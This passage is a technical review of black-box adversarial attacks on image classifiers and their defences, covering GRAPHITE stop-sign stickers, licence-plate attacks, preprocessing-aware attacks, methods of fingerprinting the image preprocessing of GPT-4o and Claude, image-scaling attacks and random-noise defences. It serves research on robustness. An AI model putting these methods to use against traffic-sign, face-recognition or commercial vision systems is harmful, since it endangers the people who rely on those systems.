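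When Feng and colleagues let the perturbation extend beyond the sign, average transform-robustness rose to 86.7% and the mask shrank to 14.4%, but the attack took 149,000 queries. This supports their explanation, though an attacker would then need something next to the sign to put the stickers on. The standard version also assumes that the attacker knows the outline of the object, which they suggest could come from a segmentation network, a model that divides a picture into objects.

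Although the test covered many pairs, it used only one picture per class and one classifier, which works on images of 32 × 32 pixels. A further test on CIFAR-10, a collection of equally small pictures of animals and vehicles, gave a transform-robustness of 87.4% over 500 random pairs, with 141,900 queries. Feng and colleagues narrowed the range of transformations for this test because the classifier often misread even unaltered pictures under the original range. Neither test shows how many queries the attack would need against a large general-purpose classifier.

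### Printed stickers

For the field tests, Feng and colleagues printed stickers for a real 30-inch-wide stop sign. They took five photographs from each of 14 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 45°. They repeated this outdoors, indoors with the lights on and indoors with the lights off, for a total of 210 photographs per attack. An object detector found the sign in each photograph, and the classifier then labelled the cropped picture.

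| Target sign | Simulated | Indoors, lights off | Indoors, lights on | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 km/h | 86% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Pedestrians | 79% | 97.1% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Turn left ahead | 80% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0% |

For the first two targets, the stickers worked better in reality than in simulation. The choice of camera positions probably helped, because 11 of the 14 were at 15° or less, whereas the simulation drew viewing angles evenly from up to 50° on either side.

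Feng and colleagues also filmed the sign from a car driving towards it in a private lot, and classified every tenth frame. The speed-limit attack worked in 97.5% of 40 frames and the pedestrian attack in 82.1% of 39. In some frames taken from far away, the detector couldn't find the sign, so they cropped the picture by hand. A fully automatic system might have missed the sign in those frames.

The "turn left ahead" attack shows how much an attack's success can depend on the choice of simulated transformations. Its stickers contained a lot of pure blue, with a brightness of 0 for red and green and the maximum for blue. The simulation changed the lighting by gamma correction, which scales each brightness value to between 0 and 1 and raises it to a power. This leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the simulated lighting never altered the blue. In reality, the printer reproduced it badly and sunlight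 changed it further. When Feng and colleagues digitally darkened the outdoor photographs, success rose from 0% to 52.9%. In the drive-by video, lowering the brightness and raising the contrast increased success from 19% to 47.6%.

The paper reports this attack in an appendix and leaves it out of its total of 420 field photographs. The two attacks in the main text worked in 399 of those photographs, or 95%. Including the third attack lowers the success rate to 477 of 630, or 76%. Three attacks on a single sign are too few to establish a general success rate, but they show that a good result in simulation does not rule out complete failure outdoors.

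A better simulation could help. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes using pairs of digital images and photographs of their printed versions, and training a network to model the difference between the digital and photographed versions. A label-only attacker could add such a network to GRAPHITE's transformations without needing the network's derivative.

Feng and colleagues also attacked OpenALPR, a program that reads licence plates. They treated it as a black box and ignored its confidence scores. The attack was untargeted, and the perturbation had to fit on the frame around the plate. The attack needed an average of 12,950 queries, about a tenth as many as the attacks on signs. The program misread the first plate in 82.5% of 40 photographs, close to the 80% in simulation. For the second plate the rate was 67.5%, compared with 86% in simulation, even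 though the program also misread 17.5% of the photographs without a sticker. These results are better evidence of a practical threat than those from the small sign classifier, but they cover only two plates at angles of 0° and 15°.

### Hard-label attacks since GRAPHITE

GRAPHITE appears to have had few direct successors. Later hard-label attacks have instead mainly reduced the number of queries needed to attack a single, unchanged view.

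Yuan and colleagues' goal for GuidedRay (2026) includes no condition about transformations, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still minimises the distance to the decision boundary. An attacker could use a faster boundary search of this kind with the EOT test that Feng and colleagues tried, and it would probably need far fewer than two million queries. But each test would still return only a pass or a fail, and the search would still stop as soon as the image passed.

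Patch attacks are closer to GRAPHITE because they also change a small area without limiting the change to each pixel. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) claims to be the first study of label-only patch attacks, although GRAPHITE had been public since 2020. It also focuses mainly on query efficiency. It reports that earlier patch attacks, which relied on scores, perform poorly with labels alone.

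HardBeat, the later attack that most resembles GRAPHITE, averages over pictures instead of transformations. *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack* (Tao, An and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack, which looks for one patch that makes the model give the target label to many pictures from the same class. HardBeat pastes a candidate patch onto up to 100 pictures and counts how many get the target label. As in GRAPHITE, the count varies gradually enough to guide a search. HardBeat also records earlier patches, so that it can return to promising ones or blend two of them, and it gives more weight to changes that have just raised the count.

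Tao and colleagues compared HardBeat with adapted versions of earlier attacks, using patches that covered 4.8% of the image. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, HardBeat found patches that worked on more than half of the test images for 25 of 90 class pairs, with 50,000 queries per pair. HopSkipJump, a boundary attack, did this for seven pairs. GRAPHITE did it for one, with an average of 128,000 queries. These results don't show that HardBeat would beat GRAPHITE at making stickers for a particular sign, because GRAPHITE builds its mask for one image, and Tao and colleagues had to cut its masks down to the size of their patches.

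HardBeat was also tested on models trained to recognise house-number digits on two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, using only 240 queries and ten pictures. Over ten class pairs for each service, the patches worked on an average of 74% of new test images. The patch has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen, which is a kind of robustness, but HardBeat pastes it into the image file at a fixed position, and its objective includes no changes of angle, lighting or distance.

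In an experiment that comes closer to a transformation, Tao and colleagues added random noise to the pictures during the attack on Clarifai to get past a defence that looks for nearly identical queries. They point out that this raised the success rate for some class pairs, in one case from 76% to 97%, but it lowered the rate for eight of the ten pairs, and the average fell from 74% to 70%. With so few queries, the attacker may not be able to average out the noise.

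## Why does a fixed preprocessing step weaken query attacks, and how does knowing it restore them?

With a fixed preprocessor, such as a crop or JPEG compression, the attacker doesn't have to allow for many possible views, but many different files become the same model input. Sitawarin and colleagues call this property invariance and use it to explain why hard-label attacks do much worse against a complete system than against the network alone.

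### Changes that disappear

Which changes disappear depends on the preprocessor:

- Cropping removes every change to the edges of the picture.
- Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel from each small area and ignores the others, along with any changes to them.
- Bilinear resizing, in its simple form, makes each new pixel a weighted average of four old ones, so opposite changes to those four can cancel out.
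- Quantisation rounds each pixel value to a fixed set of levels. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, 1/15 apart, so a value already on a level returns to it after any change smaller than 1/30 (0.033). A change of 8/255 (0.031) can vanish completely.
- JPEG compression describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for the fine ones.

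An attacker who doesn't know about the preprocessor wastes queries on changes that it removes. Queries that differ only in these changes get the same label, so the attacker learns nothing from comparing them. The changes also count towards the size of the perturbation, even though they never reach the network.

When a system uses nearest-neighbour resizing to shrink a picture from 1024 × 1024 pixels to 224 × 224, it keeps 50,176 of 1,048,576 pixels, or 4.8%. If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over the picture, only 4.8% of its squared L2 norm reaches the network, which is about 22% of the norm itself. An attack that needs a perturbation with an L2 norm of 3.6 at the network's input therefore needs one of about 16.5 in the original picture. The increase is a factor of about 4.6, the ratio of the side lengths (1024/224).

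Sitawarin and colleagues measured almost exactly this increase. They attacked ResNet-18, a standard ImageNet network, with 5,000 queries for each of 1,000 images, and recorded the adversarial distance, which is the L2 size of the smallest successful change the attack found. For untargeted HopSkipJump, the average distance rose from 3.6 without a preprocessor to 16.5 with nearest-neighbour resizing. Across all seven attack variants they tested, the distance grew by a factor of 4.4 to 4.8.

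The perturbation spreads evenly because of how these attacks estimate a direction. HopSkipJump takes an image on the decision boundary, queries randomly changed copies of it, and averages the changes, giving each a plus or minus sign according to that copy's label. Changes to ignored pixels don't affect the labels, but with a limited number of queries they don't average out to zero, so much of each step goes into pixels that never reach the network.

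More queries did not solve the problem. Sitawarin and colleagues ran QEBA, a related attack that draws its random changes from a smaller image, with 500 to 50,000 queries. Its adversarial distance levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and at every query count it was about 4.5 to 4.8 times that of an attack that accounted for the resizing.

Bilinear resizing weakened HopSkipJump even more, raising its distance to 25.5. With this method, the network's input depends on more of the pixels, but averaging those pixels partly cancels random changes. With the usual alignment of old and new pixels, the averaging shrinks what is left of a random change by about another third, which predicts a distance of about 25.

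This is the sevenfold loss of effectiveness the paper reports. Its introduction illustrates the loss with a distance of 28.5, but that figure matches the result for nearest-neighbour resizing with HopSkipJump's default settings. Tuning the attack reduced the distance to 16.5.

### Attacking at the model's own size

An attacker who knows the preprocessor can often avoid it. In Sitawarin and colleagues' Bypassing Attack, the attacker shrinks the original image to 224 × 224 and submits only images of that size. The system then has nothing to resize, so any existing attack works as it would on the network alone.

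The result is a small adversarial image, x′_m, and the attacker still needs a full-size file. The aim is to find the image z closest to the full-size original x_o that the preprocessor t turns into x′_m:

minimise ‖z − x_o‖, subject to t(z) = x′_m.

For cropping, the attacker just puts the original edges back around the adversarial image. Resizing makes every new pixel a weighted sum of old ones, so it amounts to multiplication by a matrix M. The solution is then

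z = x_o + M⁺(x′_m − x_m),

where x_m is the shrunken original and M⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of M. Many changes to the large image would produce the same small one, and the pseudo-inverse gives the change with the smallest L2 size.

Suppose the preprocessor replaces two pixels, with values 0.40 and 0.60, by their average, 0.50, and the attack has found that the network's input must be 0.53. Here M is the row (½, ½) and M⁺ is the column (1, 1), so each pixel goes up by 0.03, to 0.43 and 0.63, a change with an L2 size of 0.042. Reaching 0.53 by raising only the first pixel would require a change of 0.06. Raising one pixel by 0.05 and lowering the other by 0.05 would have an L2 size of 0.071 but leave the average at 0.50.

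Bypassing bilinear resizing takes a larger perturbation because the attacker has to change an average of several pixels rather than a single pixel. For a reduction from 1024 to 224, the same calculation gives a perturbation of the original image about 1.6 times as large as the change at the network's input. HopSkipJump's measured distance was 6.0, or 1.7 times the 3.6 it needed without a preprocessor. With nearest-neighbour resizing, where the attacker only has to change the pixels that the system copies, the distance was 3.7.

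The attack minimizes the change to the resized image, which doesn't always minimize the change to the original. In Sitawarin and colleagues' detailed results, when bilinear resizing only reduced the picture from 256 to 224 pixels, untargeted HopSkipJump had a distance of 6.1 with the bypass and 5.1 without it. This is an exception to their statement that bypassing the resizing is always better than ignoring it. The likely reason is that, with such a small reduction, neighbouring pixels in the resized image share original pixels, so reproducing a fine pattern exactly can require large changes to the original.

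The bypass also relies on the preprocessor being idempotent, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing, and on its output being able to vary continuously. Cropping and resizing to a fixed size meet both conditions.

### Steering queries towards changes that survive

Quantisation is idempotent, but its output jumps from one level to the next, so an attack that takes steps of any size cannot work directly on that output. For such cases, Sitawarin and colleagues propose the Biased-Gradient Attack, which searches in the original file but filters its queries:

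1. The attacker makes a small random change to the current image and runs a copy of the preprocessor on the result.
2. The attacker submits this preprocessed image and records how it differs from the preprocessed version of the current image. The difference is what survived of the random change.
3. After a batch of queries, the attacker averages these differences, with signs that depend on the labels. The average estimates which way to move the network's input.
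4. The attacker uses the derivative of the preprocessor to translate this into a direction for the original file. Quantisation and JPEG need a smooth approximation because of their rounding.

The estimate is biased because the differences that survive preprocessing don't cover all directions equally, but the attacker uses fewer queries on changes that the preprocessor would remove. Idempotence still matters because the system preprocesses the submitted image again. Without it, the network would receive a different input from the one the attacker recorded.

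There is usually no exact formula for getting back to a full-size file, so the attacker minimises

‖z − x_o‖² + λ‖t(z) − x′_m‖².

A larger λ forces the new file to reproduce the adversarial input more closely. A perfect match is unnecessary if the label is already wrong, so the attacker searches for the smallest λ that works. This normally takes ten trials of one query each.

The table gives average adversarial distances for untargeted HopSkipJump on ResNet-18. Without a preprocessor the distance was 3.6.

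| Preprocessor | Attack unaware of it | Attack aware of it | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 | Bypassing |
| Nearest-neighbour, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 | Bypassing |
| Bilinear, 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 | Bypassing |
| Bicubic, 1024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 | Bypassing |
| Quantisation, 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 | Biased-Gradient |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | Biased-Gradient |

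With quantisation and JPEG, the preprocessor-aware attack needed a smaller change than with no preprocessor. Rounding can enlarge a change as well as erase it, because a tiny increase can move a value just below the midpoint between two levels up a whole level. An attacker who knows the preprocessor can probably exploit this.

The gains from knowing the preprocessor depend on how much it removes. At JPEG quality 100, knowing the preprocessor reduced the distance for untargeted attacks only from 3.5 to 2.8 and did not improve targeted attacks.

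These results also depend on tuning. The table shows each attack's best result from several settings, and the 5,000 queries per image don't include the queries used to find the best setting. With default settings, the aware attack on JPEG at quality 60 had a distance of 22.2, well over twice that of the tuned attack that ignored the compression.

Neural compression, in which one neural network encodes the picture and another rebuilds it, breaks the idempotence assumption because a second pass changes the picture again. In untargeted tests on eight such compressors, the Biased-Gradient Attack still reduced the distance by a factor of 1.6 to 5, but for most of them the factor was below 2.5, compared with 6 for JPEG at quality 60. The gains were smaller in targeted attacks. On one compressor, HopSkipJump's distance fell from 92.0 to 75.2 and QEBA's from 78.6 to 75.8.

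Real systems often chain several preprocessors. If all of them are crops and resizes, the attacker can bypass the whole chain and then undo the steps in reverse order. Otherwise the attacker treats the chain as one preprocessor and uses the Biased-Gradient Attack. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this with targeted QEBA:

| Chain | Unaware | Aware |
|---|---|---|
| Resize 1024 to 256, crop to 224, quantise to 8 bits | 122.4 | 97.9 |
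| Resize 1024 to 256, crop to 224, JPEG at quality 60 | 283.1 | 153.7 |
| Resize 512 to 224, quantise to 6 bits | 89.8 | 49.0 |

QEBA's distance was 19.1 against the network alone, so knowing the preprocessing recovered only part of the attack's lost effectiveness. The paper's claim that attacks with this knowledge are as effective as attacks on the network alone holds for simple crops and resizes, but not for these chains of preprocessing steps.

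An attacker who can't identify the preprocessor can still favour changes that tend to survive preprocessing. *How stealthy is stealthy?* introduces ECLIPSE, a score-based attack that blurs its estimated gradient before each step, which makes its patterns coarser. After JPEG compression, 89% of its images lost less than 0.3 in confidence, compared with 27% for Square Attack. The paper's conclusion presents these figures as adversarial success rates, but the attack stops once the target class scores above 0.5, so an image that then loses 0.29 may no longer get the target label. Under the stricter threshold of a loss below 0.05, ECLIPSE's figure was only 19%, little better than Square Attack's.

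### Identifying the preprocessor

Preprocessor-aware attacks require the attacker to know the preprocessor, but the labels the model returns can help identify common ones. Sitawarin and colleagues do this by guessing a preprocessor and testing the guess. They first use about 40 queries to find two almost identical images that the model labels differently. Almost any further change to these images that survives preprocessing is likely to change at least one of the two labels.

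For each guess, the attacker alters both images in ways that the guessed preprocessor would erase. If the guess is right, the network receives the same inputs as before and the labels stay the same. If it is wrong, some of the alteration probably reaches the network and changes a label. A wrong guess can pass by luck, so the attacker repeats the test until the estimated chance of this is at most 1%.

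They tried this on models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, where they could check the answers against the published settings. Each test used ten ImageNet classifiers.

| What the attacker has to find | Mean queries | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing, from a list of typical settings | 48.7 | 6.8 |
| Resizing, any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 | 543 |
| Size of a central crop | 52.0 | 1.3 |
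| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70.0 | 22.8 |

The typical settings covered seven output sizes and two resizing methods. Crops are easy to identify because the attacker can use a binary search, while arbitrary resizing may require trying many sizes one by one. The attacker has to identify the preprocessor only once per system, not once per image. However, the method can only identify a preprocessor on the attacker's list, and the models tested were public, with well-documented settings.

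*Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about pictures. These models cut each picture into small square patches. Hu and colleagues asked them to count the cells in coloured grids of increasing cell size. Accuracy dropped at regular intervals, when the grid lines fell on the boundaries between patches, and the spacing of the drops reveals the patch size.

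GPT-4o, a model from 2024, showed no such pattern at first because it resized every picture to a fixed size. Hu and colleagues placed the grids on larger blank canvases of known size, and the pattern returned. This left several possible input sizes, so they compared the model's answers to the original pictures with its answers to copies already resized to each of those sizes. The answers matched most often, by a wide margin, when the copies were 512 × 512 pixels.

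One such series took 48,000 queries, but the drops were already visible with roughly 8,000 (about 200 images per cell size). The method assumes that the system doesn't crop the picture, and it may produce no result if the resizing varies at random.

### Hiding changes in the scaling step

*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022) had already introduced a hard-label attack that accounts for resizing. The attacker submits full-size images but draws each random change at the network's input size. A single gradient calculation then converts that change into one for the full-size image that mostly affects the pixels used in resizing. This projection is imprecise, but solving for an exact one every time gave only slightly better results and takes far more computation.

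Gao and colleagues divide each perturbation's L2 size by the scaling ratio, which makes larger pictures look easier to attack. The table shows their results for HopSkipJump after 10,000 queries on a classifier that decides whether a person's mouth is slightly open. The third column gives the sizes with the division undone.

| Picture size | Scaled distance | Ordinary L2 distance | Success within a scaled distance of 2 |
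|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224, no resizing | 5.26 | 5.26 | 10.8% |
| 672 × 672 | 1.73 | 5.19 | 59.6% |
| 1120 × 1120 | 1.03 | 5.15 | 90.4% |

The ordinary distance barely changes. The attacker makes a change of the same total size in a picture with more pixels, so the change may be harder to see, but the attack hasn't found a weaker spot in the network.

The same conversion reconciles Gao and colleagues' ImageNet results with the losses that Sitawarin and colleagues measured, although the two seem to conflict. Gao and colleagues report that an attack unaware of the resizing did about as well on 672-pixel pictures as on the network alone, with scaled distances of 1.42 and 1.78 respectively after 10,000 queries. In ordinary L2 terms, the unaware attack's distance on the 672-pixel pictures was 4.26, or 2.4 times the distance on the network alone, which fits the losses in Sitawarin and colleagues'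 tests. The aware version had a scaled distance of 0.45, or 1.35 in ordinary terms.

Sitawarin and colleagues adapted this attack to other preprocessors and included it in their tests. With nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024 pixels, it almost matched the Bypassing Attack in untargeted HopSkipJump (3.9 versus 3.7) but was much weaker in targeted HopSkipJump (112.6 versus 33.3).

Gao and colleagues also attacked systems that filter the picture before resizing it. One filter replaces each pixel that the resizer reads with the median of its neighbourhood, which blocks small changes to single pixels. A modified gradient estimate raised the success rate against this filter from 19% to 39% with 10,000 queries and a scaled distance of at most 1. They could not exploit the scaling step when the filter picked a nearby pixel at random instead of the median. On average, random picking gives every pixel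 in the neighbourhood equal weight, so there are no especially influential pixels in which to hide a change.

Another test used a Tencent image-analysis service, with 100 pictures and 3,000 queries for each. Within a scaled distance of 2, the preprocessing-aware attack succeeded on 51.7% of pictures and an ordinary low-resolution attack on 21.8%. Part of this difference probably comes from the use of scaled distance.

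Unlike these attacks, an image-scaling attack doesn't need the network to make a mistake, because it hides a different picture in the pixels that the resizer reads. A person sees a cat in the full-size file, but the system shrinks it to a picture of a dog, which the network correctly classifies as a dog. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced the attack and reports obvious misclassifications by services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though their scaling settings were hidden.

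Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to the small number of pixels that some resizers use. For a square picture, the share is at most (σ/β)², where β is the scaling ratio and σ is the width, in pixels, of the area the resizer reads for each new pixel. In OpenCV and TensorFlow, σ is 1 for nearest-neighbour, 2 for bilinear and 4 for bicubic resizing. At a ratio of 1024 to 224, these methods therefore use at most 4.8%, 19% and 77% of the pixels. Except in nearest-neighbour resizing, the Pillow library widens the area as the ratio grows, so it reads every pixel.

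In a study with 36 people, most participants missed the hidden picture in images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow once the scaling ratio exceeded 5, but they always noticed it in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block equally. This makes it hard to hide a whole picture but doesn't remove invariance, since opposite changes within a block still cancel out.

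Image-scaling attacks are also easier to detect than small perturbations. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) detected 99% to 100% of attacks that replaced the whole picture. Their frequency-based detectors failed once the attacker adapted to them, but the detectors that examined pixels directly kept working. Gao and colleagues' perturbations escaped three earlier detectors because the changes to the picture were so small.

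### Unknown preprocessing without queries

Transfer attackers face the same problem but can't use the target model's outputs to correct for it. Hu and colleagues built adversarial images using three other networks, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and tested whether GPT-4o gave the target class. Including GPT-4o's resizing in the optimisation raised the success rate from 78.5% to 86.5%. The same approach raised it from 13.5% to 18.5% against Claude 3.7, a 2025 model that adjusts its processing to image size.

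*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* isolates the effect of preprocessing in transfer attacks. The attacker has full access to the recognition network that the target uses and makes no queries, but the target may use a different face detector. The test used 3,000 photographs of 300 people, and an attack succeeded if the system no longer matched the altered photograph to the person. The success rate was 99% to 100% when the attacker and target used the same face detector. It fell as low as 22% when they used different detectors, although it stayed above 90% for many combinations.

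The resizing method made little difference to whether attacks carried over. The resizers used antialiasing where relevant, which makes them use more of the pixels, so the different methods may have passed on much the same information. One of the three attacks failed when the attacker built the images with nearest-neighbour resizing, but it failed even against a system that also used nearest-neighbour.

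For LowKey, one of the attacks, optimising over several detectors and resizing methods raised success in the hardest case from 66% to 90%.

A face detector also complicates the idea of a fixed preprocessor, because its crop depends on the picture. Even when the attacker and target used the same detector, LowKey's perturbation slightly shifted the detected face. The old and new crops overlapped by about 94%, but the shift undid much of LowKey's effect. The similarity between the original and altered faces rose from −0.58 to −0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1 where lower is better for the attacker.

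## What happens when the defender alters every query at random?

A fixed preprocessor treats every file the same way, so an attacker can work around it. A defender can prevent this by adding fresh random noise to each query, which takes one extra line of code and no retraining. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that this defence cut the average success rate of six attacks on ImageNet from 87.9% to 10.0%. How well it works depends on the size of the attacker's steps and on how many queries the attacker can repeat.

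### How noise hides a small step

Let ν be the strength of the defender's noise and μ the size of the attacker's step. Near an image, the loss is roughly linear. If its gradient has length G, a random step μu typically changes the loss by about μG. The defender's noise νv is also a random step, so it shifts each loss the attacker reads by about νG. The attacker subtracts one reading from another, so the two independent shifts combine to about √2·νG.

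The noise in the difference is therefore √2·ν/μ times the change the attacker is trying to measure. G cancels, so only the ratio ν/μ matters. The table applies this approximation to a defender who uses ν = 0.02.

| Attacker's step μ | ν/μ | Noise relative to the typical change | Chance of getting the sign wrong | Repeats that make noise and change equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1.4 | 30% | 2 |
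| 0.01 | 2 | 2.8 | 39% | 8 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 28 | 49% | 800 |

Without noise, a tiny step gives the most accurate slope. With noise, it makes each comparison little better than a coin toss.

The ratio means something different for Square Attack, where Qin and colleagues use μ for the size of the square. The principle still applies, since a larger square usually changes the loss more.

### How many repeats an attacker needs

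The attacker can also submit each image M times and average the answers. Suppose the true difference in loss between two images is 0.01 and the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.05. That noise level is realistic, since Byun and colleagues measured an average of 0.04 on CIFAR-10 with a noise strength of 0.01. After averaging M readings of each image, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(2/M).

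| Repeats M | Queries for one comparison | Noise in the difference | Chance of picking the better image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.071 | 56% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.022 | 67% |
| 50 | 100 | 0.010 | 84% |
| 200 | 400 | 0.005 | 98% |

It takes 50 repeats per image to reduce the noise to the size of the difference the attacker is trying to measure, and even then the attacker picks the wrong image about one time in six. At 200 repeats per image, comparing 500 pairs of images would use 200,000 queries.

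The required M is proportional to the square of the noise divided by the square of the difference. If a larger step changed the loss by 0.05 instead of 0.01, eight repeats would give the same 98%.

As with random transformations, an attacker who estimates gradients does at least as well by trying new directions as by repeating queries. At ν/μ = 2, trying 600 directions once each gives a gradient estimate with about half the variance of trying 60 directions ten times each, though the two variances are almost equal at ν/μ = 20. Random search, however, benefits from repeated queries because they make its comparisons more reliable.

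### What the theorems establish

Qin and colleagues prove three results about the defence. The first covers gradient estimation and assumes that the loss cannot change faster than some fixed rate L per unit of L2 distance. After Q + 1 steps, the average squared length of the gradient, taken for a smoothed version of the loss, is at most

C · (ν/μ + 0.71) / √(Q + 1),

where C depends on L, the number of pixel values d and other constants. A small gradient means that the attacker has almost reached a point where no small step lowers the loss any further. The number of steps that guarantees a given gradient size grows with the square of the bracket. Compared with no noise, it is 5.8 times as large at ν = μ and about 860 times as large at ν = 20μ.

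Qin and colleagues conclude that a large ratio makes the defence effective, but they derive only upper bounds on the attacker's remaining error. An upper bound guarantees a minimum of progress without ruling out much faster progress, so a bound that stays large can't prove that the attack must fail. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) make the same objection in *Dashed Line Defense*, pointing out that the argument needs lower bounds.

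The proofs are in *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), which at one point calls the resulting query count a lower bound. However, the derivation only shows that this many queries are enough, and an attacker may need fewer. The count is also very loose, since it grows with d³, which is about 3 × 10¹⁵ for a 224 × 224 colour image. Successful NES attacks on undefended ImageNet networks took between about 1,000 and 2,050 queries on average.

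The result for random search has a similar weakness. If h is the true change in the loss, the probability that noise flips its sign is at most

2Lν√d / |h|.

Qin and colleagues approximate |h| as Lμ‖u‖, and ‖u‖ is close to √d when u is normally distributed. The bound then becomes 2ν/μ. It is uninformative once ν is at least half of μ, because it has reached 100%, but the defence should work best when ν/μ is large.

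The remaining theorem covers averaging over M repeats and also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly. As M grows, part of the bound shrinks, but a term proportional to ν⁴d³/μ² remains. Qin and colleagues infer that there is a limit to how much averaging can help the attacker.

That leftover term comes from the method of proof. The proof compares the averaged readings with the loss of the noise-free network, but the averages approach the smoothed loss, which is the mean loss over the defender's noise. With unlimited repeats, the attacker is running an ordinary attack on the smoothed loss. The supplement shows that smoothing doesn't increase the constants that limit how fast the loss and its gradient can change, so the bound for an attack without noise applies, and that bound has no leftover term.

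Byun and colleagues also argue that averaging fails to recover the noise-free loss. In their example, the loss is the sum of the squared pixel values, and noise of strength 0.01 raises the average loss by about 15 for an image with 150,528 values. But the noise adds the same amount for every image, so the error cancels when the attacker subtracts one average from another. The average loss is also a better guide than the noise-free loss to how the defended system usually answers. The case for the defence therefore rests on experiments.

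### Larger steps or more repeats

Byun and colleagues tested six attacks on 250 ImageNet photographs, with up to 20,000 queries each and an L2 budget of 5. Noise of strength 0.01 lowered clean accuracy only from 76.1% to 75.5%. Even noise of strength 0.001 cut average attack success to 29.5%. They mostly kept the attacks' default settings. They considered an attacker who takes larger steps but argued that this would make gradient estimates less accurate, and they tested only averaging.

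Qin and colleagues object that this overestimates how well small noise protects a model. On CIFAR-10, NES failed on almost no images when the defender's noise ν and the attacker's step μ were both 0.01. On ImageNet, with ν at 0.02, its failure rate fell from 89.3% at μ = 0.0001 to 76.2% at 0.001 and 31.3% at 0.01. The larger steps required no extra queries. But too large a step makes the attacker's estimates less accurate. Without any defence, increasing μ from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

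Their main test of averaging used ν = 0.02 and, for gradient estimation, μ = 0.001. These values give the least favourable ratio in the first table. The attacker targeted an Inception v3 network on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and either 10,000 queries in total or 10,000 for each repeat.

| Attack | Query budget | Failure rate, M = 1 | Failure rate, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
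| NES | 10,000 × M | 76.2% | 69.1% |
| NES | 10,000 | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| ZOsignSGD | 10,000 × M | 82.5% | 74.0% |
| ZOsignSGD | 10,000 | 82.5% | 86.1% |
| Bandit | 10,000 | 60.4% | 49.0% |
| Square Attack | 10,000 | 35.3% | 17.1% |

Averaging repeated queries helped NES a little when the query budget grew and hurt it slightly when the budget stayed the same. The attack makes 60 slope estimates per step, so 10,000 queries allow at most 166 steps without repeats and 16 with ten repeats. Each step moves a pixel value by 0.005, so the attacker needs ten steps in the same direction to move it from its original value to the perturbation limit. Sixteen steps leave little room for mistakes, and ten repeats are far too few to make the estimates reliable here.

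Square Attack needed about 250 queries on average on the undefended network, so it has queries to spare. Even with ten repeats, 10,000 queries allow it to test 500 to 1,000 candidates. The L2 version supports this explanation. It needed about 1,100 queries without a defence, and averaging over ten repeats slightly raised its failure rate, from 82.2% to 84.5%. Bandit fits the explanation less well because it estimates gradients and needs many queries, yet it still benefited from averaging.

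Larger squares may help the attacker as much as repeats do. For what appear to be the same settings, the supplement gives Square Attack's failure rate without repeats as 26.4%, not 35.3%. With the largest squares, the rate without repeats was 15.4%, slightly lower than the 17.1% achieved with ten repeats. Similarly, increasing the step size to 0.01 cut NES's failure rate by 45 percentage points, to 31.3%. Adding ten repeats and ten times the query budget then lowered it only to 23.6%.

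The defender can respond by adding more noise, but this lowers clean accuracy. To limit the loss, Qin and colleagues switched to a ResNet-50 that other researchers had fine-tuned on noisy images, and raised ν from 0.02 to 0.05. Clean accuracy fell from 73.0% to 71.2%, compared with 74.9% for the undefended network. When attackers had tuned both μ and M, NES's failure rate rose from 24.5% to 42.1%, but Square Attack's rose only from 10.1% to 14.6%.

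Noise worked better on a network trained on adversarial images, where it raised Square Attack's failure rate from 15.9% to 38.6%. However, accuracy on clean images was only 58.2%, and most of the loss in accuracy came from the adversarial training.

### When the attacker sees only labels

Noise especially disrupts hard-label attacks that search along the decision boundary, where a small shift can change the predicted label. Byun and colleagues found that noise of strength 0.01 changed the label of a clean CIFAR-10 image 2.1% of the time, but changed the labels of 19% to 39% of the images queried during four hard-label attacks.

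Qin and colleagues report that on ImageNet, with noise of 0.02, HopSkipJump's failure rate rose from 15.0% to 87.9%. The failure rate of RayS, a hard-label attack based on random search, rose much less, from 6.7% to 32.6%.

A hard-label attacker can repeat each query and take the most common label. Byun and colleagues tried this with HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10. Grouping their success rates by total query budget shows when repetition starts to help.

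| Total query budget | Each query sent once | Each query repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (5 times) |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (5 times) |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (10 times) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (20 times) |

Averaging over repeated queries does worse at an equal budget only when the budget is small, although the paper concludes that it does worse in general. Without repeats, the attack barely improved after 50,000 queries, while with 20 repeats it was still improving at 200,000. A strict query limit would therefore make the noise much more effective.

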